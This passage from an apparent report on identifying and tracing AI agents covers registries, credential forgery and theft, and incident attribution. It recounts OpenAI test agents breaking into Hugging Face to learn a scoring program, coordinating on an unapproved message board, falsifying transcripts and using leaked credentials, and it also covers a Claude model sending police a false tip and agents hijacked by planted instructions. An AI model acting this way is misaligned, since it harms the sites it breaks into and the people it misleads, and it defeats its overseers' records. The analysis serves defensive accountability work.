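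A temporary code gives limited protection because people can still identify the aircraft in other ways. The map still shows an unnamed jet leaving the company's usual hangar. A plane spotter can also read the tail number when the map shows only one aircraft on the runway, and so match it to the temporary code. The match holds until the owner changes the code again, so changing it after every flight would protect the owner much better than changing it every few weeks. Similarly, an agent that shows a fresh identifier but always contacts the same clinic, employer and bank can be recognised by that pattern.

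Congress also restricted public access to the register. Section 803 of a 2024 law lets private owners ask the FAA to withhold details such as their name and address, and the FAA (2025) began accepting these requests for its websites in March 2025. Government bodies can still get the data. In July 2026 four aviation groups complained that people were combining registry information with other databases to identify owners. Their letter, AOPA's *Section 803 Operator Feedback* (2026), includes aircraft carrying medical patients and humanitarian workers among those at risk.

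The groups want the FAA to disclose only what the register's original purposes require. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, objects in particular to airports using the data to collect fees. It represents people who would have to pay those fees, and an airport that has provided a service can fairly charge for it. But the airport doesn't need a public list of home addresses to send a bill, because the FAA or a billing company could forward it.

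ADS-B messages carry no cryptographic signature, so a message alone doesn't show whether the address in it is genuine. Someone with the right transmitter can imitate another aircraft or invent one. But air traffic controllers can check messages against other evidence. Radar shows whether there is an object in the sky, and several ground stations can work out where a signal came from by comparing the times at which it reached them. A website that receives an unsigned identifier from an agent has very little to check it against, so signatures are more important for agents than they have been for aircraft.

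Drones use a newer system called Remote ID. Under US rules, most registered drones must broadcast an identifier, their position and, for drones with the system built in, the position of the control station. People nearby can receive the broadcast on a phone, but only the FAA and authorized officials can match the identifier to the owner's registration. Remote ID is the only one of these systems that leads directly to the person who can stop the machine, because that person is usually at the control station. The night porter in Lyon would like the same help with a runaway agent. But Remote ID also exposes the pilot, since an angry neighbour can walk over without knowing the pilot's name. Agents can avoid that trade-off, because an emergency number at Wayfare would give the porter someone to call without revealing where Ruth is. Like ADS-B messages, Remote ID broadcasts carry no proof that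 they are genuine.

### From open directory to formal requests

For many years anyone could look up who had registered a domain name in a public directory called WHOIS, which listed their name, postal address, email address and telephone number. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, most registrars, the companies that sell domain names, hid these details. Registrars still hold the details, and people with a legitimate reason can ask for them.

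ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates the domain name system, opened a central service for such requests in November 2023. A requester fills in a standard form, and ICANN passes it to the registrar, which decides whether to approve the request. Requesters include trademark owners, security researchers and police officers. In the service's first two years, people looked up more than 40,400 domain names but filed only about 3,700 requests, according to ICANN (2026). Registrars approved 26% of the requests and denied 55%. The rest led to partial disclosure or concerned data that was already public.

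The 55% figure makes registrars look more obstructive than they probably are. Tucows, a large registrar, explains that people often use the service for the wrong purpose, such as getting help with their own domain, and that registrars have to record these requests as denied. Tucows later left ICANN's pilot. Its *Tiered Access update* reports that its own system handled 116 requests in the last four months of 2025, disclosing data in 60% of cases and denying 6%. Many of the others lapsed because the requester didn't answer a question. Tucows attributes its results to a clearer list of what a request must contain. It is reporting on its own conduct, and its requesters may be more experienced than ICANN's. Still, the gap between the two denial rates is wide enough that a denial rate alone is weak evidence of whether an identity system works. A registry for agents should publish the reasons for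 its refusals as well as the number.

Another weakness is that registrars join ICANN's service voluntarily. At the end of the pilot, 80 registrars were taking part, covering 46% of domains. Domain Incite, an industry news site, reported that 19% of lookups in March 2025 concerned domains at registrars that had not joined. A voluntary registry for agents would have the same gap.

Approvals took 3.3 days on average that month, which is quick for a trademark dispute but too slow for an emergency. ICANN is now preparing to test a faster route with the FBI and Interpol for urgent cases, such as threats to life, attacks on critical infrastructure and child exploitation. Officers would log in through their own agency's system, so registrars would know that a request really came from the police. CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems* links the trial to a future rule that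 registrars answer urgent requests within 24 hours. Registrars could still refuse requests they didn't consider urgent, according to *Domain regulator ICANN tests fast police access to hidden domain owner data* (2026).

Logging in proves who is making a request but not whether it is urgent. In late 2025, Tucows received four requests marked urgent, none of which met the definition, and one unmarked request that did, so someone has to read each one. Around 85% of the police requests that Tucows has received came from countries where it has no corporate office, and it examines due process in these cases with particular care. An agent registry would need staff who could assess urgency and due process at any hour.

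### Checking who registered

A quick answer is no use if the registrant gave a false name. *Article 28, Database of domain name registration data* of the EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate data and have procedures for verifying it. They must publish data that is not personal and reply within 72 hours to lawful, well-founded requests for personal data, though the reply can be a refusal.

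*Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*, by SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, points out that Article 28 doesn't specify who has to verify the data or how. Austria now follows up when details look inconsistent, and owners who don't cooperate can lose the domain. Germany screens orders for risk and can quarantine suspicious domains. Both countries publish companies' contact details again, but not individuals', according to *Ab Oktober braucht jede .at-Domain eine Telefonnummer*, an article in the German industry newsletter Domain Brief. This is a sensible model for agents, since it makes the deploying company easy to find and protects private users' privacy. ICANN doesn't require this distinction between companies and individuals for generic endings like .com.

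The timing of checks matters too. ICANN's contracts generally give registrars 15 days to check a new registrant's details and confirm an email address or telephone number. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports that governments want the check done before the domain goes live, because some malicious domains are active only briefly. A 2024 study, INFERMAL, found that checks at sign-up or before purchase were associated with 70% fewer malicious registrations. Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber* says the study's researchers warned against basing rules on that result alone. Criminals turned away by a careful registrar may buy from a careless one, so the figure could overstate what a universal rule would achieve. The case for checking first is stronger for agents, because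 a runaway or malicious agent can do most of its damage in the first hour.

Even an accurate record may not identify the person using the domain. A privacy service supplies substitute contact details but leaves the customer as the registrant, while a proxy service is itself the registrant and lets the customer use the domain. Suppose a fake hotel site uses Greendoor, an imaginary proxy service. When asked who is using the domain, the registrar can truthfully reply that Greendoor is the registrant and that Greendoor's details are already public, so the registrar has nothing more to disclose.

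This happens in practice. According to ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026), ICANN received 77 complaints about requests for hidden data between September 2025 and March 2026. It closed 47 as out of scope, in some cases because the proxy's full details were already public. The investigator then has to start again with the proxy. NIS2 tries to deal with this by regulating privacy and proxy providers too, according to ERA's *Entity providing domain name registration services*. Resellers of AI models and rented browsers could fill the same role for agents as Greendoor.

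### Where the comparison breaks down

Cars and aircraft are expensive and hard to copy, whereas Ruth's wedding request alone created 200 agents. If cameras in Lyon and Lille read the same plate ten minutes apart, one of the plates must be fake, but an agent identifier that appears at 200 hotels in the same minute may be genuine. The police can also stop a car, question the driver and impound the vehicle, but an agent leaves nothing at the hotel to impound.

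Domain names resemble agents more closely because they cost little, software can register them in bulk, and the buyer may live on another continent. ICANN's policy body is working on a requirement that registrars who find one abusive domain also examine others from the same customer. The same rule for agents would let Wayfare find a fraudster's other agents after a single proven complaint.

A browser finds a website by looking up its name in the domain name system, so visitors can't reach a site through a name that the registrar has suspended or that nobody has registered. An agent, however, can keep sending requests with a revoked code or with none. Registration will therefore do less for agents than for domains unless the services with the most to lose, such as payment companies and hotels taking bookings, refuse agents without a valid registration.

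The privacy problem may also be worse for agents. Norfolk needed nearly 200 cameras to follow cars around the city. Websites already log every request, so tracking agents would take only a stable identifier and an agreement to share the logs. The Oklahoma search showed that protecting the register of names does little for privacy once somebody can search the sightings.

Rules for agent identifiers should therefore cover records of where an identifier was seen, as well as the names behind it. A hotel could keep an agent's code until the guest can no longer dispute the payment, and then delete it. Anyone who searches several companies' logs should have to record a reason first, and should receive only what they need, as with model providers' logs.

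## How each level is forged or stolen

When a criminal clones a licence plate, the fines go to the owner of the real one. An agent's ID can mislead people in the same way, and it is easier to copy. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks. Suppose Wayfare issues a signed ID to the instance that is booking Ruth's room. In tampering, an attacker changes the ID on its way to the hotel, perhaps deleting a note about past incidents. In ID spoofing, he writes an ID himself and claims that Wayfare issued it. In instance spoofing, he copies the genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent.

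A signature stops tampering and ID spoofing. If anyone changes a signed ID, the signature no longer matches, and nobody can sign a new one without Wayfare's private key. But an exact copy of a signed ID has an equally valid signature, so stopping instance spoofing requires connecting the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each output, as an existing standard does for records of where a photograph or video came from. For a booking, Wayfare could give the instance its own private key, put the matching public key in the ID, and have the instance sign every request. An attacker who found the ID in a hotel's log would then also have to steal the instance's key or trick the instance into signing his requests.

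Attackers can also copy a whole signed request and resend it. The ChatGPT request that Willison captured shows how to limit this. Its signature covers the website's address and the page, so a copy would fail anywhere else, and the signature expires an hour after it is created. The request also includes a nonce, a random value meant for one use. Within that hour, an attacker could resend the copy to the same page unless the website remembered the nonce and refused the repeat.

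### A name that anyone can copy

The AI label is the easiest to forge because a user-agent string is a line of text. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, the security company GreyNoise observed scanners posing as AI companies' web crawlers while looking for passwords and cloud keys that site owners had left exposed. The scanners used 13 crawler names from eight companies. Six names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity came from the same 824 IP addresses, none of which were on those companies' published lists. The false ClaudeBot string matched Anthropic's character for character. The name Google-Extended appeared in 263,849 sessions, although no Google crawler sends it.

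Estimates of how common such forgery is vary widely. DataDome, which sells bot protection, found the highest rate in early 2026 for PerplexityBot, with nearly 2.4% of requests fraudulent. *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* (Forrester, 2026) reports the share in its title for one brand-new website. Both figures could be right, since real assistants have little reason to visit a new site, while scanners try every address they can find.

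*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found only 33 probable fakes among 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name, and 381 among 15,132 under the name of Baidu's crawler. When more than 90% of the visits under a bot's name came from one network, the paper counted the rest as probable fakes. This method would miss the most heavily forged names, because it can't flag any visits under a name if impostors send more than a tenth of them.

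Labels can also be missing. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) planted unique strings in web pages to trace which scrapers supplied each chatbot. One scraper that supplied the chatbot Reka identified itself only as Chrome.

Websites can defend themselves by checking the visitor's address against the company's published list or checking a signature. GreyNoise warns that each crawler name has its own list and that an outdated list will make a real crawler look like an impostor. Address lists don't help with an agent on Ruth's laptop, because it uses her home connection.

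### Leaked tokens

Many services recognize an agent by an access token, and whoever holds the token can act as the agent. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how, in January 2026, the security company found the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, open to anyone. It contained tokens for about 1.5 million agents, and an attacker could have used any of them to post and send messages as that agent. Moltbook hid the tokens within two hours of Wiz's first message, but for more than an hour after that, outsiders could still rewrite existing posts.

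Wiz showed what an attacker could do but did not report that anyone had done it. Moltbook's tokens also belonged to agent accounts, which can last longer than one running instance. Still, an investigator couldn't tell whether the named agent had written a post from that period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says such leaks make large-scale impersonation possible. The site couldn't establish that its members were AIs, since a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, told Fortune (2026) that "there is no clear identity" on this new internet.

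Making tokens expire quickly limits the damage from theft. Suppose a thief steals a one-hour token at a random moment and sends one request per second. The token has 30 minutes left on average, enough for 1,800 requests, whereas a five-minute token would allow about 150. Short lifetimes help most with tokens that leak from old logs and databases, because nearly all of them will have expired.

Short token lifetimes help less if the thief is fast. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, summarizes a campaign that the security firm Huntress uncovered, in which attackers captured Microsoft 365 login tokens after users had passed their security checks. The attackers sometimes reused the tokens within minutes, and broke into 97 accounts at 79 organizations. These were people's accounts, but a stolen agent token works the same way. The attackers also registered at least 48 devices of their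 own, which stayed registered even if the victim changed their password. Short lifetimes are also useless if the thief obtains a longer-lived credential that can request new tokens.

### Acting as a trusted company

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to act as Drift, a sales chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. According to Google, the attackers exported large volumes of data from 8 August to at least 18 August. A Google analyst, Austin Larsen, told CyberScoop that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations. Each had given Drift access, so the attackers were using an approved connection. A customer who relied only on the connection's name would have blamed Salesloft, the company behind Drift.

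Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens, but Larsen warned that the attackers might already have taken sensitive data. Revoking a token doesn't disable the other keys a thief used it to find. Larsen advised customers to search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys and replace any they found. Wiz recommended replacing the credentials of every application connected to Drift.

Attackers can sometimes impersonate a company without breaking in. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used AI agents to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for secrets that applications use to log in. With such a secret, they could act inside an organization as one of its registered applications.

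A stolen signing key would be worse than a stolen token, because it would work at every website that recognizes the company. A thief with Wayfare's private key for Web Bot Auth could sign requests to any hotel, and each hotel's check would succeed.

The best protection is to keep the private key in a security chip that signs requests but never releases the key. A thief who copied every file on Wayfare's server would still not have it. But while he controlled the server, he could use the chip to sign his own requests. Wayfare could make this harder by tying the key to a runtime, so that the chip would sign only for a program whose hash matched an approved one.

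A deployer with thousands of short-lived agents can combine these defences. The protected company key would sign a five-minute certificate for each instance, and the instance would sign its requests with its own temporary key. Someone who stole a temporary key could pose as one instance for at most five minutes. But someone who took over the service that issues certificates could create any number of false instances, so Wayfare would need to guard that service most closely and keep a separate log of every certificate.

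None of this stops an attacker who hijacks the genuine agent. If a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction and Wayfare's agent follows it, the approved program on the approved server signs the harmful request with the correct key. The program's hash would still match, because the attacker has changed what the agent reads, not its code. In their report on the talks in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) therefore list hijacking through planted instructions separately from API key theft. To limit the damage from a hijacking, Wayfare has to restrict what the agent may do and have Ruth confirm unusual actions on a device the agent doesn't control.

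A fraudster who registers a shell company needs neither theft nor hijacking, since its credentials are genuine.

### Using someone else's model account

Hackers also steal access to AI models. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported that hackers had been collecting access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running AI models on another customer's account. Such credentials can also leak from unrelated services. The private messages that Wiz found on Moltbook included OpenAI keys in plain text.

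Such a theft can mislead an investigator who relies on the provider's logs. Suppose a thief uses Wayfare's API key to write advertisements for flats that don't exist. OpenAI searches its logs for the text and traces it to Wayfare's account. Wayfare says it has no record of the job, but a guilty company could delete its records and say the same. Theft is the more likely explanation if the requests came from an unfamiliar IP address and lacked the safety identifiers that Wayfare normally sends. A provider could prevent much of this abuse by letting customers restrict each key to their own servers' addresses.

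Stolen cloud accounts cause a similar problem for agents that run on open-weight models. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity blocked an AI agent looking for credentials to its Amazon cloud account, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. A thief with such credentials might be able to rent chips and run agents on them, and the cloud company's records would then list the victim as the customer.

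Lying about the model, as some resellers have done, takes no theft at all, and fingerprinting catches only some of the lies.

### People who lend their names

An attacker might forge the identity of a directing person by submitting an altered image of a passport, or by using a deepfake (AI-generated video that imitates a real person) in a remote face check. Reading the signed data on the passport's chip exposes an altered image but not a stolen passport, because the stolen passport's chip is genuine. The face check is supposed to catch the thief, but it works only if it can tell a live face from a generated one. For high-risk accounts, a company could ask the customer to appear in person, though this would exclude people who live far from an office.

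The attacker may find it easier to use a straw principal, a real person whose identity is on record for an agent that someone else controls. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* notes that the attacker can recruit, pay or coerce the straw, or steal their identity. The paper says that every system of real-name registration has produced a market in verified accounts, and assumes that China's agent system will too. Tracing such an agent would lead to a real legal person who may not be responsible.

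China's system makes straws cheaper to use because it checks each person's face once, not once per agent. If a fraudster pays someone €200 to pass the check and then registers 100 agents, each agent costs him €2. If every agent required a new check and the straw charged €20 each time, 100 agents would cost €2,000. But Ruth couldn't scan her face for each of the 200 sub-agents that looked for wedding rooms. It would be more practical to repeat the check when an account adds an unusual number of agents, moves to a new device or asks for a much higher spending limit. A willing straw can pass these checks too, but may demand more money because he has to remain available.

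The paper also argues that nobody can frame an innocent person, because an attacker can't forge the link between a person and an agent. This is true only of the cryptography. An attacker who fooled the face check could create a valid link in someone else's name. He could also steal an agent's private key from the shopkeeper's computer in Chengdu after she had registered the agent.

Chan and colleagues expect some people to hesitate before lending an agent's ID, since the borrower could ruin its reputation. That risk would deter Ruth, but not someone who registered only to sell access. Even so, finding a straw can help investigators because they can ask the straw who paid, whereas a person whose identity was stolen may know nothing.

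### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential shows whom the issuer gave it to, not who used it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) warns that the web's new identity layer will identify visitors but not show whether to let them in. If a visitor uses a stolen credential, the identification will also be wrong.

Theft can be rare and still account for most of the abuse. Suppose Wayfare has a million customers. Thieves steal the credentials of 100 of them and commit one fraud with each set, while ten other customers each commit one fraud under their own name. Investigators who trace all 110 frauds to the named customers will reach a theft victim 100 times, even though only one customer in 10,000 had credentials stolen. The real proportions are unknown and will vary, but investigators can't assume that the named customer is guilty just because theft is uncommon.

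Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to challenge them. They say an ID should probably not be the only evidence, and that everyone who can see an ID should learn if it has been compromised. For the advertisements, investigators could also follow the victims' deposits and check where the agent's requests came from.

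Guilty people can exploit this doubt by claiming that someone stole their key. Wayfare's claim is credible if it reports a theft on Monday and a fraudulent booking arrives on Tuesday, but a court should want more evidence if Wayfare reports the theft only after the court demands its records. Investigators should rely on when the hotel received the request, because whoever holds the key can write any creation time into the signature. If the key is hardware-bound, it is much less believable that someone simply copied it, but someone could still have hijacked the agent.

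### Difficulty and damage

An AI label is the easiest level to forge. For the other levels, including a person's identity, the difficulty depends more on how people protect the credential than on its level.

| Level | An easy way in | What one success gives the attacker | How the victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Copy a line of text | Access to sites that trust the name | Sites start checking addresses or signatures |
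| Instance | Find a leaked token | One agent's access, until the token expires or someone revokes it | Revoke the token and start a new instance |
| Deployer | Find a secret in published code | Everything that the application may do | Replace the secret and any others the thief has seen |
| Model provider | Steal an API key | Use of the victim's model account | Replace the key and dispute the bill |
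| Directing person | Pay someone to pass an identity check | Agents registered in that person's name | A person whose identity was stolen has to clear their name with each company and authority |

Paying someone to lend their name may be much easier than extracting a company's key from a security chip, and copying a secret from published code may be easier than either. A person's name is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence for a hotel than the deployer's signature.

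The damage does tend to increase. A stolen instance token usually affects one agent, but the theft of Drift's tokens potentially affected hundreds of organizations. A stolen personal identity may affect only one person, but the harm can last far longer. Wayfare can replace a signing key in an afternoon, while Ruth can't replace her face and may have to persuade a bank, several agent companies and the police that she didn't commit the fraud.

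Demanding stronger identification everywhere could also encourage theft. If every hotel required Ruth's verified name before quoting a price, her credential would pass through many more systems, and a thief could use it in many more places. Ruth would be safer using it once, when she opens her account with Wayfare, and letting her agent carry short-lived credentials that are worth little to a thief.

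## Tracing an incident back to its source

Tracing an incident means working back from a harm, such as the 5,000 fake reviews that Ruth's sub-agent 137 posted on a travel site, to whoever or whatever caused it. Investigators may want to stop the harm, find its cause, warn others who are exposed, or hold someone responsible. These tasks need different levels of identity.

The travel site could delete the reviews and block the sender without knowing who anyone is, but the agent might carry on elsewhere. To stop the reviews at their source, the site needs help from Wayfare, which can end the agent's process. An instance ID lets Wayfare stop that copy of the agent without stopping the others.

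To find the cause, an engineer has to read what sub-agent 137 read before it started posting. The engineer needs that instance's log and, preferably, the version of the model it ran on. Knowing Ruth's or Wayfare's name wouldn't explain why the sub-agent started posting.

Warning others requires a list of the other websites that the sub-agent visited, which is in Wayfare's log, and a list of the other customers that use the same model, which the model provider has. Those customers' agents might fall for the same hidden instruction.

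Only a legal person can be held responsible, and which person depends on the cause of the incident. If Ruth asked for fake reviews, Ruth is responsible. If an instruction planted in a web page hijacked an agent that Wayfare had protected badly, the responsible party may be Wayfare or whoever planted the instruction. It usually makes sense to find the cause before seeking the user's name, because identifying the user may expose the wrong person.

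### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on Thursday 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, closed the hole, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were or which model they ran on. A fuller account followed on 27 July in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Together they give this sequence, with times in UTC:

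| Date | What happened | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face could reconstruct | Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from a Hugging Face production server | OpenAI |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face |
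| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first enquiry a day earlier, to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On either date, OpenAI enquired as a customer and possible victim.

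OpenAI's alert came almost six days after the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, and it concerned the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and the link might have taken much longer to find.

### How the two companies matched their evidence

After the alert, OpenAI's staff examined an account the agents had been using to store files at another company. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an internal OpenAI server.

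None of these clues would have been enough alone. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. They had got into the storage account with a leaked password or key, which was also available to others. The hostname is better evidence, but an outsider who had taken over OpenAI's server would have left the same one. Together, the clues are hard to explain unless the two companies were looking at the same intruder, and OpenAI could then check its agents' own records.

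Before 20 July, the identities in Hugging Face's evidence were mostly those of victims. The user credentials belonged to people who had accidentally exposed them. The agents also worked from a machine they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as an account holder would have blamed someone whose credentials had leaked.

Model fingerprinting probably wouldn't have led to OpenAI either. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no outsider could have had samples of its behaviour to compare.

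### How many agents, and since when

Published counts of the attackers differ widely. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives a count of roughly 700, compared with an earlier belief that there had been one or two. The higher figure comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and did the study for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

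Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared board that nobody at OpenAI had approved, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These are the best available figures because the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. Hugging Face had only what it could recover from its own servers and the machine the agents had taken over. Its reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, but hundreds of agents that share credentials and tools can look like one intruder from the outside.

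The start date depends on what counts as the attack. The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July because it includes preparations on other companies' systems. Wijk and colleagues date the attack on Hugging Face itself from 11 July, which fits OpenAI's record of the first data taken from a production server. The six days in the Washington Examiner's description of an attack by 700 agents roughly match how long the message board had been active by 13 July, not the length of the break-in.

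### The levels that mattered

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed." People at OpenAI had started the test, but none of them had asked for a break-in. A search for someone who had directed it would have ended with an employee who had started the test and knew nothing about Hugging Face.

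The deployer was the level of identity that mattered for stopping the attack. Hugging Face defended its own servers without knowing who the intruder was, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. OpenAI began ending the test runs about five and a half hours after its alert. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of research models, though staff found one more version running on 29 July. An instance ID would have helped little, because ending one copy would have left hundreds of others with the same credentials. A contact number would have helped more, because if Hugging Face had recognized the hostname on 13 July and known whom to call, OpenAI could have started ending the runs nearly a week earlier.

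Finding the cause required records of individual instances. Hugging Face inferred from the outside that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave much the same explanation on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that many agents already had the answer they were supposed to find. These agents thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

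The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough. But OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. An agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up may look for another way to cheat, even if the answers are well hidden.

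Instance records can also be falsified. The agents researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful falsification. The falsifications were all small, so they don't undermine the overall account, but they could matter a great deal in a case that depended on one command by one agent. Deployers should keep the authoritative log where agents can't write to it, and investigators should compare it with the victim's log, as Hugging Face did when it matched the recovered commands to its own platform's records.

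The agents had chosen their own names, which also caused confusion. One called itself PHASEONE10841, and another with the same task took a similar name. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent. An identifier assigned by the platform would have prevented this mistake.

However, a family tree of parent agents and sub-agents would have missed much of the coordination. OpenAI's test had launched these agents separately, so none was another's parent. The second PHASEONE agent still handed out hundreds of assignments through the board, and the recipients often passed work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. To trace this work, investigators needed the messages between agents as well as the record of which agent started which.

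Warning other affected services again depended on the deployer. Hugging Face advised its own users to replace their access tokens before it knew who was responsible, but it couldn't know where else the agents had been. On 28 July OpenAI reported that during the incident its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. The agents had used one account as a relay and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

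The model level mattered less than usual because OpenAI was both deployer and provider, and nobody else ran the research model. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers do use, had also taken part. The test versions ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't prove that a customer's agent would behave the same way. If another company had run the test on OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have had to warn every other customer doing similar work, and it would have needed the model's name and version to do so.

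### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, while OpenAI's agents were still active, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

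Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Anthropic's report, published two days later, also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before doing so. Police stressed that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

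A detective who receives a tip like this first wants to know whether it comes from a person with real knowledge. She can't tell just from knowing that an AI wrote it, because a frightened witness might have asked an assistant to fill in the form. The witness's name would settle the question, but requiring verified names would drive away many of the people the site is meant to hear from.

The deployer can answer an investigator's questions without naming anyone. If the request had carried Anthropic's signature and an instance ID, the detective could have asked Anthropic whether a customer was behind that session. Anthropic could have replied that the session was an internal test and that the tip was invented. If a customer had been involved, it could have confirmed only that, and left a court to decide whether to ask for more.

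The delay is a separate problem. Better identification would have helped the police solve it only if they had thought to ask, and nobody in Philadelphia had any particular reason to suspect Anthropic. The company could have searched its own records for every form that its test agents had submitted to outside websites. Developers that run agents on real websites should produce such a list every day and have someone read it. Incident-reporting laws can set a deadline for telling the victim, but a deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident is of little use if the developer isn't looking for incidents.

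As in the Hugging Face case, the deployer came forward, which makes both cases easier to trace than many future ones will be. An anonymous person running an open-weight model at home would have no reason to compare credentials with the victim or call the police.

### How far a trace gets

Neither case tested the last part of the chain, because neither had a customer at the end of it. With an agent like Wayfare's, a full trace has four links: from the action to the instance, to the deployer, to a customer account, and to the person who gave the instruction. Suppose the links hold with the following probabilities, which are invented.

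| Link | Probability that it holds | Probability that the trace gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| Action to instance | 0.95 | 95% |
| Instance to deployer | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deployer to account | 0.90 | 85% |
| Account to person | 0.60 | 51% |

Each value in the last column is the product of the probabilities up to that point. A trace reaches the deployer in about 94% of cases (0.95 × 0.99), but reaches the person in only about 51% (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.60).

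Multiplying assumes that one broken link doesn't make another more or less likely. That is doubtful, since someone who hides their name may also tamper with the agent's ID. But the assumption matters less than one might expect. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the 40% of incidents in which the last link breaks, and the trace reaches the person 60% of the time. If they never overlap, they add up to 5 + 1 + 10 + 40 = 56%, and the trace succeeds 44% of the time. The deployer's figure stays between 94% and 95% either way.

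A more serious problem is that the average can hide how rarely a trace succeeds in cases of fraud. Suppose 80% of incidents are accidents and 20% are frauds, and the account leads to the right person in 70% of the accidents but only 20% of the frauds. The average for the last link is still 60%. If the other links are equally reliable in both groups, a trace reaches the person in 59% of accidents but only 17% of frauds. The hotel can usually deal with Wayfare alone after an accident, so the trace is least reliable in the cases where someone needs the person's name.

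A trace can also fail because logs have expired. If Wayfare kept its logs for 60 days, a trace that began on day 81 would stop at Wayfare.

A second route can make up for a broken link. In the Hugging Face case, the hostname and the shared storage account led straight to OpenAI, so nobody had to identify an instance first. Suppose clues of this kind lead to the deployer half the time, independently of the main chain. They would then recover half of the 6% of traces that fail to reach the deployer, raising the share that succeed from 94% to 97%. These clues don't help link an account to a person.

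### Does only attribution carry legal force?

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that harmed people need more than monitoring of agents. It compares four ways of holding agents accountable. Operators or the public can watch what agents do, agents can build public reputations, engineers can block harmful actions in advance, or a legal process can trace a harmful action to a specific legal person. The paper's thesis is that only the last of these, which it calls attribution, carries legal force.

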